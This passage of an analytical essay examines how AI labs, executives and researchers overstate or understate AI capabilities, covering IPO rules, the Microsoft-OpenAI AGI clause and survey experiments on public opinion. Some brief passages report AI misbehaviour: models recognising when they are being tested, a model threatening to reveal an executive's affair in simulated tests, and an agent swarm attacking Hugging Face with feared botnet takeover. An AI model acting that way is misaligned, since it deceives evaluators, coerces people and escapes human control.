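It mattered because Anthropic has promised to act when its models reach certain levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had made a related criticism in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". The conclusion could still be true, but an unsupported "very low" reassures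 readers about what a model can do much as an understatement does.

There is also strong evidence against the idea that insiders mostly keep quiet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the August report disclosed a good deal that Anthropic was not obliged to reveal, some of it alarming. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he asked why people had needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace. The companies had said publicly that AI was speeding up their research, but many outsiders had not believed them. More candour alone would not have fixed that lack of trust.

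Full disclosure would not always make AI look stronger, because companies can keep quiet about failures as well as successes. Naam's case for slower progress used internal data from OpenAI and Google, but he could not make the same comparison for Anthropic because it had not released data of that quality.

### Executives

Understatement is hardest to find among executives. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Anthropic's own count, AI was writing over 80% of the company's code in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. He was right that the share would rise greatly, but he expected it to happen much too soon.

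Executives who buy AI have made similar mistakes. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the head of the payments company Klarna, announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 he told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that the company was hiring people again.

Clark believes the error now lies mostly with people outside AI research and companies. In a lecture at Oxford, published in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he said that much of the world "seems to be in denial" about what AI can already do, let alone what it will do in a year. His main evidence was his own company. When he returned from parental leave in February 2026, some colleagues had stopped writing code and were supervising Claude instead. This is good evidence that a software company can reorganise itself around AI, but people in other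 kinds of work who have seen less change may not be in denial, because their work may have changed less.

Unlike most executives, Clark also made dated predictions. He expects that by April 2027 a team of people and AI will make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize, and that by December 2028 AI systems will design their own successors without help. If both predictions come true on time, his case that the public was underestimating AI in 2026 will be much stronger.

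## Why speakers exaggerate and why they hold back

People who announce AI results usually have reasons both to exaggerate and to hold back. An executive who needs investors gains from a bold claim, but the company's lawyers may prefer a cautious one. How boldly speakers describe a result depends largely on who is listening and how soon someone could check the claim.

### Rewards for strong claims

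The need for money is greatest at companies that plan to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Its owners hoped for a valuation of about $2 trillion. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that the valuation was based on a forecast of $190 to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, more than forty times the 2025 figure.

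Hardly anyone would pay that price without expecting AI to become much more capable. Anthropic encouraged this expectation in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) quotes the company's belief that AI will transform every sector of the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet". Anthropic may well believe this, but its share price also depends on investors believing it.

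Smaller companies provide more direct evidence that strong claims bring in money. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups that databases listed as AI companies, and in about 40% of them it found no evidence that AI was important to the product. Companies with the AI label raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other software companies, though better companies may have been more likely to get the label. Outside analysts had often applied it, so the founders had not necessarily lied, but those who benefited from the label had little reason to correct it.

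Recruiting is often cited alongside money as a reason to exaggerate, because ambitious researchers want to work where the most important results come from. But caution can attract staff too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's appeal, and he gives no figures.

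The competition for attention affects everyone who speaks in public, including journalists and critics. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman (2012) studied nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found that readers were more likely to email the ones that inspired awe, anger or anxiety. Promises about AI tend to inspire awe, and warnings anxiety. The study was about news in general, but the headlines about Brockman's "AGI era" fit the pattern.

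Academics need to publish, and journals favor new and striking results. Christiaan Vinkers and colleagues (2015) searched the abstracts of medical papers for positive words such as "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented". The share of papers using them rose from 2% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014, and better research is very unlikely to explain an almost ninefold increase. In machine learning, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt (2018) described papers that credited a new design with gains that came from tuning. They picked examples and did not measure how common the problem was. The same incentive can lead academics to understate what AI can do, because striking failures are publishable too. "The Illusion of Thinking" got far more attention than it would have with a title about errors in long procedures.

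### Costs of strong claims

Exaggeration damages a speaker's reputation only if someone can expose it while people still remember the claim. Weil deleted his post about the Erdős problems because the mathematician who kept the list could refute it at once. A prediction of superintelligence within ten years can't be refuted until the ten years have passed. Concern for reputation therefore restrains academics and mathematicians fairly well, but forecasters much less.

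American regulators also punish false claims about AI, which they call "AI washing". In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the sale of shares and investment advice, fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed that it used AI to analyse its clients' data when it did not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, acted against DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one. The FTC also pursued Workado, which claimed 98% accuracy for a detector of AI-written text that scored 53% on general text, only slightly better than guessing.

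In the most serious case, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025. They say he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI made customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were making them by hand.

All of these cases concerned what a particular product could do at the time. American courts generally dismiss vague optimism as "puffery", meaning talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. The law therefore discourages false measurements and false capability claims but has little effect on claims that a new age has begun, so executives who follow legal advice may find such claims safer to make than specific ones, such as error rates.

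Trade secrecy mostly leads to silence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety, but gave the model's exam scores in detail. A company can keep its methods secret and still boast about results. Secrecy also makes strong claims harder to check, so it may encourage as much overstatement as it prevents.

A laboratory may also keep quiet because it fears speeding up a race. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research and released it only when public models had nearly caught up. It added that it generally did not publish research that would advance capabilities. The fear is reasonable, since a rumour about mathematicians' progress was one reason OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium problems. But it seems to restrain a company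 only weakly once the company has customers to keep. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic's customers use its services more when it releases new models, and that the company described a steady stream of overlapping releases as part of being at the frontier. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Clark said in his Oxford lecture that commercial and geopolitical rivalries were "drowning out" questions about the survival of the species.

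### Share offerings in 2026

American law restricts what a company can say when it first sells shares to the public. Before it publicly files a registration statement with the SEC, it may not offer the shares, except by privately sounding out large investors. The SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After the filing, the company may generally make written offers only through its prospectus. It can still give customers the kind of factual information it normally publishes. When *Playboy* printed an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 listing, Google had to add the interview to its prospectus.

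Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO registration on 1 June 2026. Its announcement, quoted in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026), said little more than that an offering would depend on market conditions. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO* explains that the company could not sell shares or accept offers until the registration took effect. When a columnist asked about the filing, Anthropic cited the quiet-period rules and gave no answers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Trading began on 19 November.

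Amodei, however, published an essay between Anthropic's confidential draft and its public filing, warning that AI agents might soon take over the internet. OpenAI had also filed confidentially in June, and in July Altman told a podcast that humanity was in the singularity. By late October he had ruled out a listing that year as "ill-advised". The rules evidently did not stop either man from making sweeping claims about AI, perhaps because neither was talking about shares or earnings. Their main effect was that reporters could not get answers about Anthropic's finances and governance.

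The rules affect the prospectus differently, because a company is liable for false statements and misleading omissions in it even if it did not intend to deceive. Leaving out a real danger could be very expensive, while adding a remote one takes only a paragraph. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that companies commonly list many risks. Even Anthropic's stated purpose, to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, comes with a disclaimer: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose." The length of a risk list is therefore poor evidence of how likely a company thinks a disaster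 is.

### The clause that put a price on "AGI"

For almost seven years, the word "AGI" had legal consequences for Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license it "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, using only the loose definition in the company's charter.

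A 2023 agreement defined AGI more concretely. According to documents reported by The Information in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This threshold had little to do with intelligence, since a mediocre system could meet it with enough sales.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI. Confirmation would still end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive right to offer access to the models through its Azure cloud service, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise end in 2030.

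The companies dropped the arrangement on 27 April 2026, after a dispute over Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft had hinted at challenging the deal but took no legal action. Microsoft (2026) published the new terms, under which its licence is no longer exclusive. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives OpenAI's payments as 20% of revenue. They continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was dead.

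| Terms | Incentive for OpenAI | Incentive for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: OpenAI's board decides | To declare AGI early, though it depended on Microsoft's money and computers | To insist that AGI was far away |
| 2023: $100 billion profit test | To promise large profits; calling a model "AGI" would achieve nothing | To hold OpenAI to the test, which protected Microsoft for years |
| October 2025: expert panel | To collect evidence that outsiders would accept | To demand strict proof, though it now had less to lose |
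| April 2026: no clause | To use the word whenever it helps | To welcome high expectations, as a large shareholder |

In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to declare their own AGI milestones. He proposed economic growth of 10% as the real test. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave him a good reason to say so, but the view is also sensible.

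There is less evidence that the clause affected how OpenAI spoke. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" four months after the clause ended. If he had said it before April, lawyers could have quoted him in a dispute over the contract. The timing fits the idea that the clause had restrained OpenAI, but the launch of a much stronger model explains the remark at least as well.

### Amodei's reasons for restraint

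In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits of powerful AI:

1. Market forces would bring most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did, so talking about risks could change more.
2. A company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist, or as if it wants to distract people from the downsides. He also thought that too much "talking your book", which means promoting what you have money in, was bad for the soul.
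3. He disliked the grandiosity of leaders who talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation.
4. A science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration, makes people take the claims less seriously. It also brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

The worries about propaganda and science fiction concern credibility, and would matter even to someone certain the benefits were real. None of Amodei's four reasons for restraint is a reason to make AI sound weak. He wrote in the same essay that most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks. He was restrained in his choice of subject, but much less so in describing how powerful he thought AI would become.

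In that essay he also rejected the idea of a "Singularity" that transforms the world within seconds or days, because experiments and construction take time. His predictions covered the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, and he wrote that everything in them "could very easily be wrong".

Amodei's language became more urgent in 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he still criticised earlier warnings for exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". Yet he described a "rite of passage" that would test "who we are as a species", which also has religious overtones. By June, he was comparing political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

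In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He called on companies to slow down, which he thought would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers from the extra time. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

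His claim about benefits had also become bolder. In 2024 he expected great medical progress within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", without that condition. He may have thought powerful AI was about to arrive, since he had said in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026. But readers of only the later sentence would not know the forecast had once depended on a system that might never exist.

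Amodei attributes his call for a slowdown to the faster progress and the Hugging Face incident. METR later found evidence of the acceleration at Anthropic, so his first reason had some basis. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares that September, and we can't tell from the timing how much each of these factors influenced him.

### Are warnings a form of marketing?

Many people suspected that the warnings about AI were marketing. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" (a company's first public share offering) among the common readings of Amodei's essay. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of that month's warnings might be "PR and marketing", although they had also shocked her. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people called the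 Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the similar charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his company's market position, because she finds him candid about objections and about where he might be wrong.

Some people argue that warnings about the dangers of AI are insincere. They reason that calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful, which attracts investors, and that fear of AI leads to rules that favour established companies.

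Criti-hype can help a seller when a warning implies that a model is capable. For example, anyone who says a model could help build a biological weapon implies that it knows a lot of biology. But many of the dangers Anthropic listed have more to do with poor control than with power. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes the company's admission that models may recognise tests, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". That is unlikely to appeal to a bank choosing software to handle payments. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether the companies can keep growing.

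Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026) reports that demand for Anthropic's shares was many times greater than supply and that the price rose 17% on the first day. But investors may have bought because of the growth and despite the danger. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, AI shares fell sharply, according to Dagens PS, which counts against the theory that alarm helps sell shares.

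The prospectus is a better test of whether Anthropic uses fear to attract buyers, because the company wrote it for investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger "quite a lot" and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If Anthropic thought fear attracted buyers, it missed its best opportunity to use it. Mowshowitz also reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. In his September essay, Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic can therefore be seriously criticized for sounding less worried when it was asking for money, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint.

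The claim about rules is harder to settle. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. That would protect most start-ups, but one trying to catch up with Anthropic would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. Limiting how fast all companies can develop AI could also preserve the current ranking, although Anthropic would be among the first companies slowed down. A Los Angeles Times columnist objects instead that the regulation big AI companies prefer is "tantamount to self-regulation". Such rules would benefit those companies by being weak, which is a good reason to read each proposal closely.

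Warnings could help a company in both ways and still be sincere, because people often profit from saying what they believe. Amodei was already working on AI risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

Companies have also acted on their warnings by holding back their own work. OpenAI delayed some of its work on Astra in August, and in late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did badly in safety tests. If OpenAI had only wanted the model to sound dangerous, it could have released it with a warning. It may have feared lawsuits more than catastrophe, but either way it thought the model could do real harm.

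Anthropic's record is more mixed. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call to slow down, saying the call was about future models that could fully automate AI research. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research on safety work, according to Hindustan Times. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much it gave up.

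Some warnings come from people who have little or nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" as they raced towards self-improving superintelligence. NDTV reported that he left before he had earned the right to shares in the company. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. They can still be wrong, and they may enjoy the attention, but the hope of selling shares does not explain what they say. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at over 10%. He still worked for the company, so his support is less independent.

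A speaker's motive affects how much we can learn from a warning, but it does not settle whether the warning is true. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Its developer would warn you 90% of the time if it were, and 30% of the time if it were not. A warning should raise your estimate to 25%. If marketing leads the developer to warn 90% of the time in both cases, a warning is not evidence of either danger or safety, and your estimate should stay at 10%.

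We then need evidence that does not depend on the speaker's honesty. Amodei's timeline of 6 to 12 months for the botnet ends between March and September 2027. Well before then, independent testers could measure how many machines a swarm of agents can take over in a closed network and how long it can control them.

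## What the public takes from these claims

Complaints about hype usually assume that strong language changes what people believe. If it doesn't, people who criticize an executive for announcing the singularity are worrying about the wrong thing. Two experiments with American adults tested parts of this assumption. One varied the date by which experts expected powerful AI, and the other varied how human the AI sounded.

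### Changing the date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and that it could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

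Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for limits on automation, money for retraining or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's study, which UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reprints. Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance in time affects people's judgements. Under that theory, a danger two years away should feel more concrete than one 36 years away, so the early dates should have caused more worry and more demand for government help. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about unemployment than in the group that had read nothing, but no change in policy preferences.

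UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who had read about rapid AI progress predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but did not meaningfully change their view of when jobs would disappear.

Accounts of the study disagree about which date caused worry. The university's article first suggests that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then states that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog went further and reported that 2060 caused more worry than 2026 did. The abstract rules out the claim that shorter timelines generally made people more anxious. It is compatible with the 2060 finding but doesn't break the results down by date, so only the university's account supports that finding.

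Even if that finding is right, it does not prove ScienceBlog's version. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.20 points on some scale and the 2026 text by 0.12, each with a margin of error of 0.18. Only the first increase would be statistically significant, but the 0.08-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. The same article reports that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about a distant one.

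Group size partly explains why the combined result was clearer than the separate ones. If the four groups were equal, each had 610 people. Chance alone can produce a gap of five or six percentage points between two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question. The study could therefore have missed a small effect of the date, but probably not a large one.

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people because it seemed more credible than the 2026 one, but they did not test this. If they are right, the experiment measured how people react to an early forecast they doubt, and people who believed it might react quite differently. Doubting it was reasonable, since 2026 is nearly over and people still do the work of nurses and teachers.

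Earlier experiments also found that people's views on automation were hard to move. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three studies by Zhang in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. GovAI's *Trend across time* describes another experiment, in which researchers asked Americans whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, either in the next 10, 20 or 50 years or with no period given. Americans disagreed more than they agreed, and the period made no significant difference.

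### Changing the wording

Critics of AI hype have been at least as concerned about words such as "thinks" and "decides" as about the dates in claims. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words change readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of published articles. They also took a short test after each article, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, which left 815 people.

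The articles were about either language models or the recommendation systems used by Netflix or Amazon. Each set came in two versions with the same content. One version used verbs that suggest a human mind and presented the AI as the one acting, while the other used plainer verbs and treated the AI as a tool. For example, the first described models whose thinking and decisions nobody fully understands, while the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

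Hou and colleagues questioned the same people before and after reading, so they could subtract each reader's existing opinions. They then compared the average change in answers between the two versions. If readers of the human-like version became 0.3 points more worried about losing control of AI, and readers of the plain version 0.2 points, the wording would account for only 0.1 points. The other 0.2 could come from the content of the articles or from answering a survey twice.

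Hou and colleagues used 13 measures, which covered responsibility for harm, loss of control, the replacement of human workers, safety testing and AI's overall impact on society. They judged the results by Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and anything above about 3 usually counts as moderate evidence. A Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is little or no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one.

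| Comparison | Measures favouring little or no effect | Inconclusive | Measures favouring an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like or plain wording, all articles | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Articles on language models only | 7 | 5 | 1 (weak evidence) |
| Articles on recommendation systems only | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Before and after explicit warnings | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The last row covers a fifth group of 97 people, who read explicit warnings instead. Their articles were an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that one reading session could change anyone's opinion.

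After reading the warnings, people took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, but with only 97 readers the first figure implies an average shift of at least half a standard deviation of the individual changes. That is a substantial effect for less than an hour's reading. The less favourable view also counts against the idea that warnings make the product look better, since one of the three texts was Anthropic's own. Investors might react differently from the public.

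The warnings did not much change readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, although the articles described that danger.

The evidence from the warnings also has a weaker design than the comparison of wordings. The analysis had no control group for these 97 readers, so some of the shift may have come from people guessing what the researchers wanted after three alarming articles. On safety testing, everyone also answered one set of questions before reading and a different set afterwards. If the second set happened to invite gloomier answers, measured confidence would have fallen even without the warnings. This problem cancels out in the comparison of wordings because both groups answered the same questions.

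Hou and colleagues acknowledge limits to their main result. Their participants were all in the United States, and 61% were under 40. The researchers surveyed participants only once, straight after reading, so they could not tell whether the effect of the warnings lasted or whether human-like language affects people gradually. Nearly nine in ten participants had already used a chatbot and had presumably met phrases like "the AI thinks" many times, so a few more pages of such language might not change their opinions even if years of it had shaped them.

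### What the experiments leave open

The two studies suggest that the content of a claim matters more than the date it gives or the verbs it uses. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, reading any forecast of job losses slightly raised concern, but the forecast year made no clear difference. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, an explicit argument that AI is dangerous shifted opinion, while the choice of verbs had little effect.

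But the warnings differed from the other articles in tone as well as content. One passage includes the phrase "the clock ticking" and compares the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the dramatic language. To do that, researchers would need to test a calm version of the same warnings.

Neither study used the word "singularity". Replacing "thinks" with a plainer verb doesn't change what an article reports, but replacing "the singularity has begun" with "AI research has sped up" does. The word's effect on readers might therefore be closer to that of the warnings than to that of the human-like verbs. Or it might have almost no effect, because many readers don't know the word and the executives who use it rarely explain it. Menon and Zhang's readers, by contrast, learned what "transformative AI" was supposed to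 do to jobs.

Researchers could directly test what people take from these claims without much difficulty. Everyone would read the same report of a new result. One group would also read Altman's remark about the singularity, another a plain statement about faster progress, and a third a definition of "singularity". The researchers would ask people what they understood, and would need to ask them again some months later.

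The effect of repetition over years is much harder to study, but there is some reason to expect one. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely various statements were to be true in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students' confidence in the repeated statements rose, whether true or false. The statements were general knowledge that the students had little stake in, so we can't assume that repetition has the same effect on belief in claims about AI, which people constantly hear argued over.

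On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", creating a rough test of how the public responds to a term related to "singularity". TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* reported that American searches for the new term roughly tripled at one point before settling down. By late November, The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reported that CNN's Harry Enten had found that people in all 50 states searched for "artificial intelligence" more often than the new term over the previous month. Both findings can be true if few people searched for the new term to begin with.

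Searches show curiosity, however, and reveal little about whether the new name makes AI seem more capable or more frightening. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, thinks it is futile to hope that the name will sway opinion. HotNews.ro's *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență* reports that he told the news agency AFP that if "artificial" scares people, "super" sounds even more worrying. His view is an informed guess, and comparing polls from before and after the change would not settle the question either, because OpenAI's agents were in the news that autumn and many people's reaction to the term will depend on what they think of Trump.

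### What people expect and fear

Many Americans expect large changes from AI that they have not yet felt. *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, from Fox News, reports a poll of 1,004 registered voters around the beginning of March 2026. In it, 53% thought AI would change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. That ten-point rise is fairly modest, given that several company heads announced a new age during the period. In the same poll, 53% found AI not very useful or not useful at all in their own daily lives. Surveys can show how much of the companies' story the public already accepts, but not what caused those opinions.

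Fear of losing work is also common. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Workers gave about the same estimate whether or not they used generative AI in their jobs, so the fear does not seem to depend on first-hand experience.

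In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Shorouk News' *استطلاع*. About three quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Three years earlier, in the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 49% of Americans chose "too fast" and 2.5% "too slow", according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

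Most of the apparent 15-point rise in alarm about the pace of AI could come from how the pollsters handled people without an opinion. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 19% of respondents were uncertain, while the three answers in the newer poll add up to 99%. Among the AIMS respondents who gave an opinion, about 60% chose "too fast".

Concern about losing control predates the dramatic warnings of September 2026. In the Fox poll six months earlier, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. In mid-September, days after Amodei's call to slow down, Public First polled about 2,100 adults for Politico on whether AI might destroy humanity. Kommersant reported in its headline that 63% believed in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse. That figure combines 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. People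 can mean very different chances by "moderate", so the poll shows at most that 37% considered the risk significant or worse.

Public First also found that 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue. Later the same week, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported from a poll of 2,051 adults that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The two polls' results are compatible because "pause", unlike "stop", sounds temporary, but politicians could still quote whichever poll suited them.

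CBS News also found that people tended not to trust AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves. This doesn't show that people disbelieve what the companies' leaders say, though it is often read that way. Someone who believes superintelligence is coming because Altman said so may want the government to supervise him for that very reason. To measure belief, a pollster would have to quote a specific claim, such as that the singularity has begun, and ask whether it is true. The published results of the September polls cover danger, speed and control, but not how many people think AGI or superintelligence already exists.

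### Percentages without definitions

Even a direct question about AGI would be hard to interpret, because the answer depends on what people think the term means. Researchers in Sweden asked 1,026 people which developments they expected AI to bring. Only 28.4% expected AGI, compared with 82.6% who expected medical breakthroughs. AGI was the least expected of the six developments, behind even a superintelligence that people could not control. Taken literally, this ranking makes little sense, since any superintelligence would also count as AGI. Perhaps people know uncontrollable machines from films, while "artificial general intelligence" sounds like a technical product.

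An overall figure also hides differences in what respondents mean by a term. Suppose half the people in a survey take AGI to mean a very good chatbot, and 50% of them expect it. The other half take it to mean a machine that can do any job, and 6% of them expect it. The overall figure would be 28%, which describes neither group. If a company then launched an impressive chatbot and more people adopted the first meaning, the figure would rise even though nobody had changed their mind about what machines will be able to do. Specialists' answers also depend on how a milestone is defined, as their forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" showed.

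The word "sentient" raises similar problems. About 20% of Americans think some current AI systems are sentient, according to Humanist Perspectives, which drew on the AIMS data. Some may believe that a chatbot can suffer, while others may only mean that it reacts to what they type.

The Census Bureau's survey of American businesses now asks whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. In the responses from 19 October to 1 November 2026, 13.9% of firms did not know whether they used it, up from 9.6% in the previous round, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering "no" fell by almost four points, and the share answering "yes" hardly changed. The new term may have confused firms that don't use AI and would otherwise have answered "no". But the data files do not record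 when the new wording began, so it may have had nothing to do with the rise.

Pollsters can avoid part of the problem by describing an ability instead of using a label such as AGI. For example, they could ask whether a computer program will be able to do an accountant's whole job without help by the end of 2030. People would still disagree about what counts as help, but most would be answering roughly the same question, and someone could check in 2031 who was right.

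## How governments take up the words

Officials hear the same claims about AI as everyone else, but they can write them into budgets, laws and treaties. Sometimes they hear them in person, as at Clark's lecture at the IMF meetings. It is hard to tell whether such claims change policy, because a politician who proposes a law a week after a famous warning may have wanted it for years. The best evidence of influence is a record in which officials name their source. Without one, it helps to check whether the policy came after the claim and whether the official already favoured it.

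### Human reasoning "next year"

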